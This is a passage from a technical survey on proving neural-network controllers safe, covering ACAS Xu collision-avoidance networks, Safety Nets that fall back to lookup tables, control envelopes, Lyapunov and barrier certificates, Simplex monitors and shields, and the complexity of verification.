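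The method divided the possible starts into 198,764 boxes. When it could not prove a box safe, it cut the box into eight and tried again, at most twice. Each box could lead to several advisories, and each of those to several more, so the method merged sets of states whenever it had more than five. Merging kept the running time manageable but loosened the bounds. A start counted as proved only if the intruder also left the 8,000-foot circle within 20 seconds.

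After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, the method had proved 90.3% of the starts safe. It proved the smallest share, about 75%, when the intruder approached from the left or right. The remaining 9.7% are undecided, and the method cannot distinguish a real collision from a loose bound. The 90.3% is a share of the possible geometries, some of which are much more common in the air than others, so it does not mean that nine encounters in ten are safe. Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could hand control to a more robust controller in the unproved cases.

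### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system, with all 45 networks, is safe for every heading and for speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft that carries the system and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, so a failure would be hard to attribute to anything but the system itself.

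One method rounds each state to a grid (quantisation) before the network receives it. The verifier then only has to run the network once per grid cell, without reasoning about its neurons, so the size and type of the network do not matter.

The search starts from the collisions and works backwards. While an advisory is in force, the turn rate is constant, which makes the motion linear, so the verifier can compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given that advisory, then goes back another second. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, it has found a path from normal flight to a collision. If every branch ends before reaching such a state, the quantised system has no such path.

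Bak and Tran divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts, and the search usually found a path within a minute. The aircraft still collided when they replayed the encounters without rounding, so the faults are in the original networks and are not side effects of quantisation.

In one encounter, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into danger. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles are the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider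 this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions per batch. The aircraft with the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

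Bak and Tran did not report testing the original lookup table in the same states, so it is unknown whether the table would have avoided these collisions. If the table also fails there, a network that agreed with it perfectly would have crashed in the same way, so proving agreement would not have ensured safety. Otherwise, the network's departures from the table caused the collisions, and a proof of top-1 equivalence would have ruled them out. The answer may differ from case to case. The table offers the same five advisories, so it may be no better at saving an aircraft that is too slow to escape. But it should give matching scores at −180 and 180 degrees, which a network is not guaranteed to do.

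Bak and Tran also used the method to prove the quantised system safe in a narrower range, with speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and no restriction on the intruder. The proof took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs to 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at up to 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the analysis to continuous time.

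### A reference that permits several actions

All of these methods have to follow the network through many steps. A different kind of reference makes one step enough. Instead of a single action, it gives a set E(x) of permitted actions for each state, which control engineers call a control envelope. The claim to prove is then

- for all x in S, f(x) ∈ E(x)

where S is a set of states that the system cannot leave while every action is a permitted one. Both kinds of agreement are special cases. If E(x) contains only the reference's action, the claim is top-1 equivalence, and if E(x) is the interval from u(x) − ε to u(x) + ε, it is ε-equivalence.

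In the example, a command v between −1 and 1 belongs in the envelope if it keeps the next state, 1.2x + v, within [−2, 2]. The table compares this envelope with the tolerance of 0.6 around the clipped controller and omits commands that the actuator cannot carry out.

| x | Within 0.6 of u(x) | Envelope E(x) | h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 to −0.4 | −1 to 0.8 | −0.3 |
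| 2 | −1 to −0.4 | −1 to −0.4 | −0.6 |

The two rules coincide at x = 2, the state that limited the tolerance to 0.6. At every state between −2 and 2, the envelope is wider and h stays inside it.

Someone has to prove that the envelope itself is safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, rely on a logic for programs that mix computer steps with differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α, and α* means that α repeats any number of times. Their main example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes, and a the following car's acceleration, which ranges from −B (full braking) to A. The safety claim is

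start → [(control; c := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = −a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T})*] p > 0

Here a prime marks a rate of change over time, not the next state, and c is a clock that ensures the controller runs at least every T seconds. Since the loop may repeat any number of times, a proof covers a trip of any length, whereas many closed-loop verifiers guarantee safety for only seconds.

The control part is the envelope. It always permits full braking, permits coasting under one condition, and permits any other acceleration under another. Conditions of this kind follow from the stopping distance. If the car is closing the gap at speed w, full braking uses up w²/(2B) of the gap before the approach stops. The car may therefore hold an acceleration a for T seconds if enough room remains afterwards:

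p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B)

Suppose B = 5 m/s², T = 1 second, the gap is 25 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s. Coasting leaves a gap of 15 metres, and the car needs 10 metres to brake, so the envelope permits coasting. Accelerating at 2 m/s² leaves 14 metres, but the car needs 14.4, so the envelope forbids it.

A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks the proof that this envelope is safe. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. A second tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new acceleration. Engineers normally use such formulas to monitor a controller while it runs, but Teuber and colleagues give them to a network verifier, which searches for values of p and v such that

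- the invariant holds at (p, v)
- a = f(p, v)
- the envelope forbids a at (p, v)

If no such values exist, the network never leaves the envelope, and the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network. The query contains only one copy of the network and no trajectory.

The formula contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which splits the formula into simpler queries, replaces each polynomial with linear approximations and passes the results to an ordinary verifier. A counterexample to an approximate query may be spurious, so Mosaic isolates the surrounding region in which the network computes a single linear function and uses an SMT solver to check the exact polynomials there. The procedure remains sound and complete for ReLU networks.

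The researchers tested the method on adaptive cruise control, vertical collision avoidance and steering under uncertainty. For collision avoidance, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and listed every region of counterexamples in unsafe ones. They report that existing closed-loop verifiers could not give guarantees over unlimited time because their approximation errors were too large. The method needs a suitable envelope that someone has already found and proved. Researchers have done this for collision avoidance and cruise control, but not for every plant. A narrow envelope may also exclude safe actions, so a network that leaves it is not necessarily dangerous.

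### Certificate functions

Where no envelope exists, researchers can look for a function of the state whose values prove that the system behaves. Let F(x) = g(x, f(x)) be the state that follows x under the network. A Lyapunov function V proves that the system converges to a target at 0. For continuous V and F and a bounded region S = {x : V(x) ≤ k}, it has to satisfy two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
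- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in S except 0

The value of V falls at every step, so the state can neither leave S nor settle anywhere but at the target. If it is enough to avoid forbidden states, a barrier function C will do, and its conditions are weaker:

- C(x) > 0 for every forbidden x
- if C(x) ≤ 0, then C(F(x)) ≤ 0

If the conditions hold, a system that starts where C is zero or negative stays there and never reaches a forbidden state. Each condition covers one step, but together they guarantee safety for unlimited time, as an envelope does.

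For the network h, V(x) = |x| satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on all of [−2, 2], because V(F(x)) = 0.9|x|. For f, the same V fails the conditions between −1/13 and 1/7, where the network's offset pushes the state away from 0. V still decreases wherever |x| is above 1/7, which proves that f brings the state to within 1/7 of the target. Choosing V(x) = |x − 1/7| instead proves that the state converges to 1/7. A failed check may therefore mean only that V was a poor choice, and finding a good V can be as hard as checking it.

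Researchers often train a second network to serve as V or C. If the plant model is also piecewise linear, then V(F(x)) − V(x) is one large ReLU network, and an ordinary verifier can check whether its output is negative throughout the region. The annual competition for network verifiers includes two sets of such problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

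One set of queries concerns a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables. Its designers trained the controller and the Lyapunov function with a method called CT-BaB. Each of the 80 queries covers a ring of states, k₁ < V(x) < k₂, with randomly chosen limits, so proving them all would certify the whole region only if the rings covered it. The model of the drone is itself a small network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so a proof holds for the approximation. Applying the proof to the equations would require a bound on the difference between the two, which is another equivalence problem.

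The other set comes from Cersyve, a collection of tools for training and checking barrier-like certificates. It has nine control tasks, some linear and some nonlinear, with two to six state variables. Each task has two certificates, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The verifier must prove, over the entire bounded state space, that the certified set contains no forbidden states and that the system cannot leave it. Competition problems usually cover only a small neighbourhood of one data point.

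The 2026 competition used 12 of the Cersyve networks, each with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues publish the results as totals over all benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, but that figure does not show how many control certificates it proved and how many it refuted.

### What a safety proof leaves out

Those who prefer agreement answer that an approved controller does more than avoid collisions. The tables that Julian and Kochenderfer built for their two systems also reflect penalties for unnecessary alerts, for reversing an advisory and for strengthening or weakening it. The safety property includes none of these penalties. A system that ordered a sharp turn at every distant intruder might easily be proved safe, but airlines would not want it. The car's envelope likewise permits full braking at any moment, even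 on an empty road.

There is some evidence that this is a real problem. To prove HorizontalCAS safe when turn rates vary by 0.2 degrees per second, Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks keep the aircraft further apart but alert more often. This made the system easier to prove safe, but it gave up part of what the original table was designed to achieve.

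Engineers can add some of the missing requirements to the property, for example by prohibiting a second reversal. A limit on false alarms is different because it applies to an average over the encounters that occur, not to every state. Simulation measures averages well, so a proof of safety and a simulated alert rate could together replace much of what agreement would have guaranteed. But engineers would have to identify each of the approved controller's requirements, including those that nobody wrote down.

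The reference itself may also fall short of absolute safety. The table's design balances the probability of a collision against a penalty for alerts, while a reachability proof fails if a collision is possible, however unlikely. A network that fails such a proof is therefore not necessarily worse than the table it replaces. Julian and Kochenderfer expected that they could not prove safety for the full range of accelerations in the model behind the VerticalCAS table, so they assumed a narrower range.

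The other objection is that every safety proof described here depends on a plant model, which describes how the aircraft moves, whereas a proof of agreement only compares two functions. The reference's approval is usually based on models too, but may also be based on experience. ACAS Xu has flown on NASA's Ikhana, an unmanned aircraft, and what engineers learned from those flights applies to a network only to the extent that the network gives the same advisories.

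The example shows that a network can pass its safety checks and still tolerate less error in the plant's factor than the reference does. The clipped controller keeps the state within [−2, 2] for any true factor up to 1.5. The network h passed every safety check at 1.2, but because it uses weaker commands, it keeps the state in that range only up to 1.3. An engineer could guard against this by requiring the envelope to work for every factor from 1.2 to 1.5, but the only command it would then permit at x = 2 is −1, which is also the reference's command.

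## The view that the reference should stay in the running system

A network does not have to agree with its reference everywhere if the system can use the reference's answers where the two differ. Engineers can find in advance the inputs where the network is wrong or where no verifier can prove it right, and store the reference's answers for only those inputs in a table called a Safety Net. At run time, the system checks this table first and uses the network only when it finds no entry, so it never acts on the network's mistakes.

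When a proof fails because a query times out, the engineer adds that part of the input region to the table, which uses more memory but keeps the system correct. The verifier therefore does not need to be complete, but it does need to be sound. If it wrongly reported that the network agreed with the reference, the table would not include the inputs where the network's action was wrong.

In the one-dimensional example, the network f stays within 0.15 of the clipped controller u except for inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could divide [−2, 2] into eight boxes of width 0.5 and bound f − u in each box with the interval arithmetic of differential verification.

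| Box | Interval bounds on f − u | True range | Outcome for a tolerance of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| five boxes from −2 to 0.5 | at most 0.15 | at most 0.15 | proved at once |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.2 | stored |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.2 | stored |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.15 | proved by an exact solver |

The table has to cover two boxes. Without the exact solver it would cover three, and the system would be just as correct.

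### The Safety Net for ACAS Xu

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to the collision avoidance tables. They treat the tables as the requirement because they are part of the system's published standard. They object that the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked have no explicit link to that standard, so proving them would not be enough for certification.

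They worked on one slice of the state space, with both aircraft at the same altitude and flying at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Only the distance and the two angles then vary. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the slice into 304,000 boxes whose edges are the table's own grid values, so that every corner of a box is a table entry.
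2. For each box b, collect the set T(b) of advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Run DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, to show that the set N(b) of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box lies inside T(b). DeepPoly returns either "proved" or "unknown".
4. Pass the unknown boxes to Reluplex and to Planet, another solver for ReLU networks.
5. Store the table entries for every box that still has no proof.
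6. At run time, check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, return the table's advisory, and otherwise run the network.

DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each type of network tested, and the solvers took another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly worked well where the advisories' scores are far apart. The boxes left for the solvers were mostly those where the advisory is a turn, which also matter most for safety.

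The condition N(b) ⊆ T(b) is weaker than top-1 equivalence. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so a proof there shows that the network and the table choose the same action. In the other 13%, the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. It could give a weak left turn at a corner where the table gives a strong one, as long as the table gives the weak turn at another corner of the box. This is the relaxed claim suggested at the start for inputs near a jump in the table.

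*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises results for two network designs. Networks with 50 neurons in every layer gave the table's advisory 95.4% of the time and needed 162 kB of stored entries. Networks whose layers narrow towards the output agreed 95.8% of the time and needed 39 kB. The summary lists the sizes of the networks themselves as 122 MB and 218 MB. These sizes are hard to explain, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,000 parameters, so 45 of them should take up about 2.4 MB.

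Agreement rates of this kind overstate how accurate the network is when an intruder is close. Damour and colleagues report that 95% of the advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", against 15% below 5,000 feet, and that the network's accuracy falls as the intruder gets closer. Extending the method to all speeds would also mean checking 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, each with two more variables.

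### Sweeping the grid points

Christensen and colleagues dropped the verifier. Instead, they ran each network at every grid point of its table and stored every point where the network's advisory differed from the table's. They used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the two simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had released. Training and testing on the same data would normally be a mistake, but they did so because the aim is to memorise a finite table.

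| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory, desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The vertical networks are wrong at only one point in 45, yet the stored points make up 99.4% of the vertical system's total size. There are about 800,000 stored points, and the data structure uses roughly 280 bytes for each. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact encoding with 17 bytes per point would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte).

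They also searched for the network design that leaves the fewest errors. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. Training the network to name the best advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, typically cut the share of stored points by a factor of ten or more. Damour and colleagues had found the reverse, and Christensen and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to differences in network design.

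The horizontal networks probably also suffer from the jump between −180 and 180 degrees that Bak and Tran suspected in one of their collisions. Giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle would remove the jump, but Christensen and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Boxes and grid points

Unlike a proof over boxes, which covers every real-valued input in them, a sweep covers only the grid points. An aircraft's state will almost never be exactly at one, so Christensen and colleagues round each measured state to the nearest grid point before they consult the stored points or the network. The network therefore receives only inputs that the sweep has checked.

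Rounding can move the state a long way. The horizontal grid has a point every 9 degrees, so the bearing may be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, that error moves its position about 3,100 feet to one side. The distance between grid points grows from 25 feet near the aircraft to 8,000 feet at the edge of the range.

Whether rounding changes the advisory depends on how the original system looks up scores in its table. If it takes the nearest entry, as in the policy plots of Julian and Kochenderfer, rounding gives the same result. Christensen and colleagues say that the original table-based implementations instead interpolate the scores between grid points, and they call their rounding a deliberate departure. Suppose two advisories, A and B, score (1, 0) at one grid point and (0, 3) at the next. With interpolation, B scores higher than A from a quarter of the way across.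 With rounding, A remains the advisory until halfway. Between a quarter of the way and halfway, the Safety Net and the interpolating table give different advisories, even though the sweep found no error at either grid point.

Rounding also gives up the smoother behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues saw as a benefit of their networks.

Storing advisories instead of scores imposes a further limit. Julian and Kochenderfer trained their networks on the scores because ACAS X uses them to choose an action when there are several intruders. ACAS X also averages scores when its sensors leave the state uncertain. The networks that Christensen and colleagues selected no longer supply usable scores, so their Safety Net reproduces the table only for one intruder in a known state.

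### Comparison with a plain table

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB of memory that a full table-based system needs. They report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one order of magnitude for the vertical system. But the full system covers far more states than HorizontalCAS, which fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second.

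The Safety Net is more closely comparable to an ordinary array that stores only the advisory, using one byte per grid point. The array would give identical answers, since the Safety Net rounds every state and outputs only an advisory. It would need 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, less in each case than the Safety Net that Christensen and colleagues built. The compact encoding would make the vertical Safety Net smaller than the array, at about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the array to 17.4 MiB.

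A Safety Net has to store the coordinates of every exception, whereas an array doesn't need to store coordinates because an entry's position identifies its grid point. At 17 bytes per exception, the Safety Net saves memory only if the network is right at more than 94% of the points. At 280 bytes, the network must be right at more than 99.6%. Christensen and colleagues are correct that even a very poor network can be made safe this way, but the result may be larger than the table it was meant to replace.

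The balance could shift for larger tables. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range of ACAS Xu, with grid steps similar to those of HorizontalCAS, has about 1.2 billion states per network. That is more than four orders of magnitude above the 53,792 they swept. For ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, the gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude. If each of 40 networks were still right at 99.65% of its ACAS Xu states, it would leave 4.2 million exceptions. At 21 bytes per exception (five coordinates and an advisory), the Safety Net for all 40 networks would take up about 3.5 GB. That is nearly 14 times smaller than the 48 GB array, but still about seven times too large for the 512 MB flight computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison. The networks might also do worse on a richer table. Christensen and colleagues present their sizes as a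 demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified system.

A coarser grid would reduce the number of exceptions. The thinned ACAS Xu table described at the start has 120 million points, so at the same accuracy there would be only 420,000 exceptions, which would take up about 9 MB. Engineers can also compress the table without a network, as Boniol and colleagues do with binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

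### What the European regulator asks for

The case for a Safety Net rests on memory and on the need to persuade a regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in 2024. Christensen and colleagues match Safety Nets to the paper's objectives and single out three.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What the sweep offers |
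|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | a numerical bound on how much worse the network may do on new inputs | no grid point is new, so the gap is zero |
| LM-10 | a check of the trained network against its requirements | the table is the requirement, and the sweep checks every entry |
| IMP-11 | the same check on the final software, built into its component | the sweep, repeated on the final software |

LM-04 is normally the hardest of the three. Statistical learning theory gives generalization bounds, but they are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, as the guidance acknowledges. In its comments on robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. An exhaustive sweep avoids both problems by making the set of inputs finite.

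The mapping is an argument by Christensen and colleagues, not a decision by the regulator, and parts of it need more work. For IMP-11, EASA expects the component to be tested on the hardware that will fly, but the published Safety Nets ran on a workstation. Repeating the sweep on flight hardware should be practical. At 46 microseconds per advisory, 36.5 million points take about 28 minutes, and a processor 50 times slower would finish within a day.

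EASA also asks applicants to show that the network is stable when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. A small fluctuation can push a rounded state from one grid point to the next. The sweep proves that the system matches the table at both points, but not that its reaction to the fluctuation is appropriate. No Safety Net covers states outside its input region, so the aircraft needs a separate monitor to detect them. Detecting such states is another of EASA's objectives.

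Damour and colleagues expected that a regulator might want more than agreement with an approved table, because engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to individual requirements. They added simulations that compare the hybrid system with the original tables. They also set out their reasoning in a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, based a similar argument for ACAS Xu on the standard that a joint working group of two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, was drafting.

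That standard, AS6983 (ED-324 in Europe), was still forthcoming when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026. EASA is also revising its guidance. Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA still called it "Proposed Issue 03" in a 2026 discussion paper on its approach to AI.

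The proposed text renumbers LM-10 and IMP-11 but keeps their substance. It splits LM-04 into a bound that the applicant predicts in advance and a check of that bound after training. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net satisfies the check by construction, but they concede that statistical bounds are still too loose for the prediction.

EASA is also drafting rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported the agency's first formal rule proposal on AI, with a second to follow in 2026. The first covers assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as moving toward requirements for specific domains.

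### Switching to a checked controller

A Safety Net intervenes wherever the network might differ from the reference. An older design, the Simplex architecture, intervenes only when the difference would be dangerous. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them.

Let R be a set of states that the system cannot leave under the reference u, and let g(x, v) be the state that follows x under the command v. At each step, the monitor applies this rule:

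- if g(x, f(x)) is in R, apply the network's command f(x)
- otherwise, apply u(x)

Either way the next state is in R, so a system that starts in R stays there. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, which can be any size or type, and even badly trained.

On the plant x′ = 1.2x + v, with R = [−2, 2], a useless network that always commands v = 0.5 would, by itself, drive the state from 1 past 2 within two steps. With the monitor, the system behaves as follows.

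| Step | State | Next state under the network | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 (network) |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.54 | −1 (reference) |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.75 | 0.5 (network) |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.60 | −1 (reference) |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 0.5 (network) |

The state stays within [−2, 2] but never settles, and the command keeps jumping between 0.5 and −1. The reference alone would have brought the state from 1 to 0.04 in two steps. Switching therefore preserves the property that the monitor checks, but it can perform much worse on other measures, such as comfort, fuel consumption and actuator wear.

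Engineers can reduce the jumping by keeping the reference in control until the state is well inside R, but then the network runs less often. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues treat this trade-off as a design problem for an aircraft that switches between a neural network and a linear quadratic regulator, a linear control law that minimises a quadratic cost. The regulator has a known zone of operation in which the aircraft never stalls, accelerates too hard or exceeds its structural limits. They aim to run the network for as long as possible while ensuring that the aircraft can always recover within a fixed time.

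A shield is a monitor that works on single actions. It holds a set of permitted actions for each state, like the control envelope of the previous section, and replaces any action outside the set. If there are finitely many states and actions, a program can compute these sets. It first removes every action that might lead to a forbidden state. It then removes every action that might lead to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. Because a shield enforces the envelope at run time, it doesn't require a proof before deployment that the network never leaves the envelope, which is what Teuber and colleagues provide.

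Shields often change the action as little as possible, which can leave the system with no safety margin. In the example, the permitted command closest to 0.5 at x = 1.7 is −0.04, which takes the state to the limit of exactly 2. The shield then applies −0.4 at every step to hold the state there. If the plant's factor were 1.21 instead of 1.2, the next state would be 2.02, which is above the limit.

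### Extracting a reference from the network

All of these designs need a trusted controller, but sometimes the network was built first and no such controller exists. Engineers can then try to extract one by training a simpler policy to imitate the network and verifying that policy instead.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), extracts a decision tree from the network. It runs the current tree in the environment, records the states that the tree reaches, and labels each with the network's action. It then trains a new tree on all the states collected and repeats. The states come from the tree's own runs because a tree that makes a mistake ends up in situations the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward, so that a small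 tree uses its few branches to get those states right.

A tree is much easier to verify than a network, because each path through it is a short list of simple tests. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. In these tasks the trees performed as well as the networks they came from, so there was no reason to keep the networks.

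In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues keep the network and use the extracted policy as its shield. Their method searches for a short program, such as a linear formula, whose actions stay close to the network's. It then looks for an invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave under the program. If the invariant misses some starting states, the method finds another program for those and joins the two with an if statement. At run time, the network chooses the action unless the predicted next state lies outside the invariant, in which case the program takes over. The program can be much cruder than the network, since it only has to keep the system safe.

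Extraction is less promising for ACAS Xu. The system already has a trusted reference, and the problem is the reference's size. Julian and Kochenderfer cite earlier work in which networks compressed the collision avoidance table better than decision trees did.

### Trusting the monitor

With a monitor, the safety proof must cover the monitor instead of the network. For Simplex and shields, it must also cover the plant model. Suppose the true factor in the example is 1.3, but the monitor uses 1.2. At x = 1.25, the monitor predicts that a command of 0.5 leads to a state of exactly 2 and approves it, but the real state goes to 2.125. The reference alone would have kept the state within [−2, 2], as it does for any factor up to 1.5. The system with the network and monitor is therefore less tolerant of modelling errors than the reference alone.

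The monitor could instead check the command for every factor up to 1.5. It would then reject the command of 0.5 at every state above 1, whereas with the factor 1.2 it accepts that command at states up to 1.25. Sensor errors also make the monitor reject more commands, because a command must pass the check at every state consistent with the measurement.

A Safety Net needs no plant model, since it only checks whether the current input is in the table. This is its main advantage over Simplex, but it also means that agreement with the table does not rule out collisions. Its monitor consists of rounding, a search and a table, all ordinary software that existing aviation standards cover. But if the search missed a stored point, the system would use the network on an input where engineers know it is wrong.

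The fallback must also be small and fast enough to run on board. The clipped controller in the example is so small and fast that there would be no reason to replace it with a network. References that engineers want to replace are often too large or too slow. For example, the predictive controller of Hertneck and colleagues was too slow to keep up with its reactor model, so it could not take over in an emergency. A simpler backup control law could take over, but engineers would first have to prove from which states it can keep the reactor within its limits.

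## How large a network and input range can be proved

Most of the proofs described so far depend on a verifier finishing in time, and often it does not. Reluplex spent over four and a half days on a single ACAS Xu property, and Z3 ran out of time on every pair of lane-keeping networks. Complexity theory explains why some instances must take this long but does not predict which ones. Verifiers have become far faster since 2017 on the small networks used in control engineering.

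### From a Boolean formula to a network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the list of neurons active at a violating input, a linear program can quickly find a violating input. The proof that it is NP-hard turns an arbitrary Boolean formula into a network, so a fast verifier would also be a fast SAT solver.

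Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable of the formula, with 1 standing for true. The formula consists of clauses, such as "p or q", that must all be true. For each clause, let s be the sum of its terms, where "not p" counts as 1 − p. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − s) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network has two outputs:

- y₁ = 1 − the sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses
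- y₂ = the sum of xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables

The second output is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The formula is therefore satisfiable if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. For "(p or q) and (not p or q)", the first output is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − q)

Setting q = 1 and p = 0 gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so the formula is satisfiable. The input p = q = 0.5 also gives y₁ = 1, but it doesn't qualify because y₂ = 1. For "p and not p", y₁ = 1 − (1 − p) − p = 0 for every p, so no input qualifies.

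The annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks of this kind, with 2 to 100 variables each. Ladner and colleagues explain that half of the formulas are satisfiable. Since the designer knows every answer in advance, the set can expose a faulty verifier.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* extends the argument to ε-equivalence, showing that in the worst case, comparing a network with an extended copy of itself is as hard as verifying an arbitrary network. Given any network N and a property to check, the proof uses N as the reference and builds a second network from N and an encoding of the property. One way to build it is to find a ReLU expression v(x) that is 0 where N violates the property and positive elsewhere, then add ReLU(ε − v(x)) to one of N's outputs. The two networks then differ by ε exactly where N violates the property,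 so a tool that could quickly rule out such a difference could also quickly verify N.

### When there are only a few inputs

The formula construction needs one input per variable, so it produces hard problems only when there are many inputs. Controllers often have five or six. For a fixed number of inputs, a simple procedure settles every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the width of the network:

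1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive at a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in the input space. With n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries divide the space into roughly nᵈ pieces.
2. On each piece, the first layer is linear, so the neurons of the second layer divide it again in the same way.
3. After L hidden layers there are roughly n to the power L × d pieces, and the network is linear on each. A linear program per piece decides whether the claim holds.

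An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Fifty hyperplanes, one per neuron in a layer, divide five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece in the same way, so six layers produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ pieces. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but still far too many to list.

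*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, no algorithm can have a running time such as 2ᵈ × n³, in which the number of inputs, d, affects only a constant factor. Under the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes that SAT needs exponential time even when every clause has three terms, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d for networks of fixed depth, and in proportion to the depth when d is fixed. The simple procedure is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

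Their proof starts from a problem about graphs. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. Given a graph whose nodes have k different colours, the problem is to find a clique with one node of each colour. Froese and colleagues build a network with only k inputs, one per colour, and a single hidden layer:

- Each node has its own whole number, and an input selects a node by taking that value.
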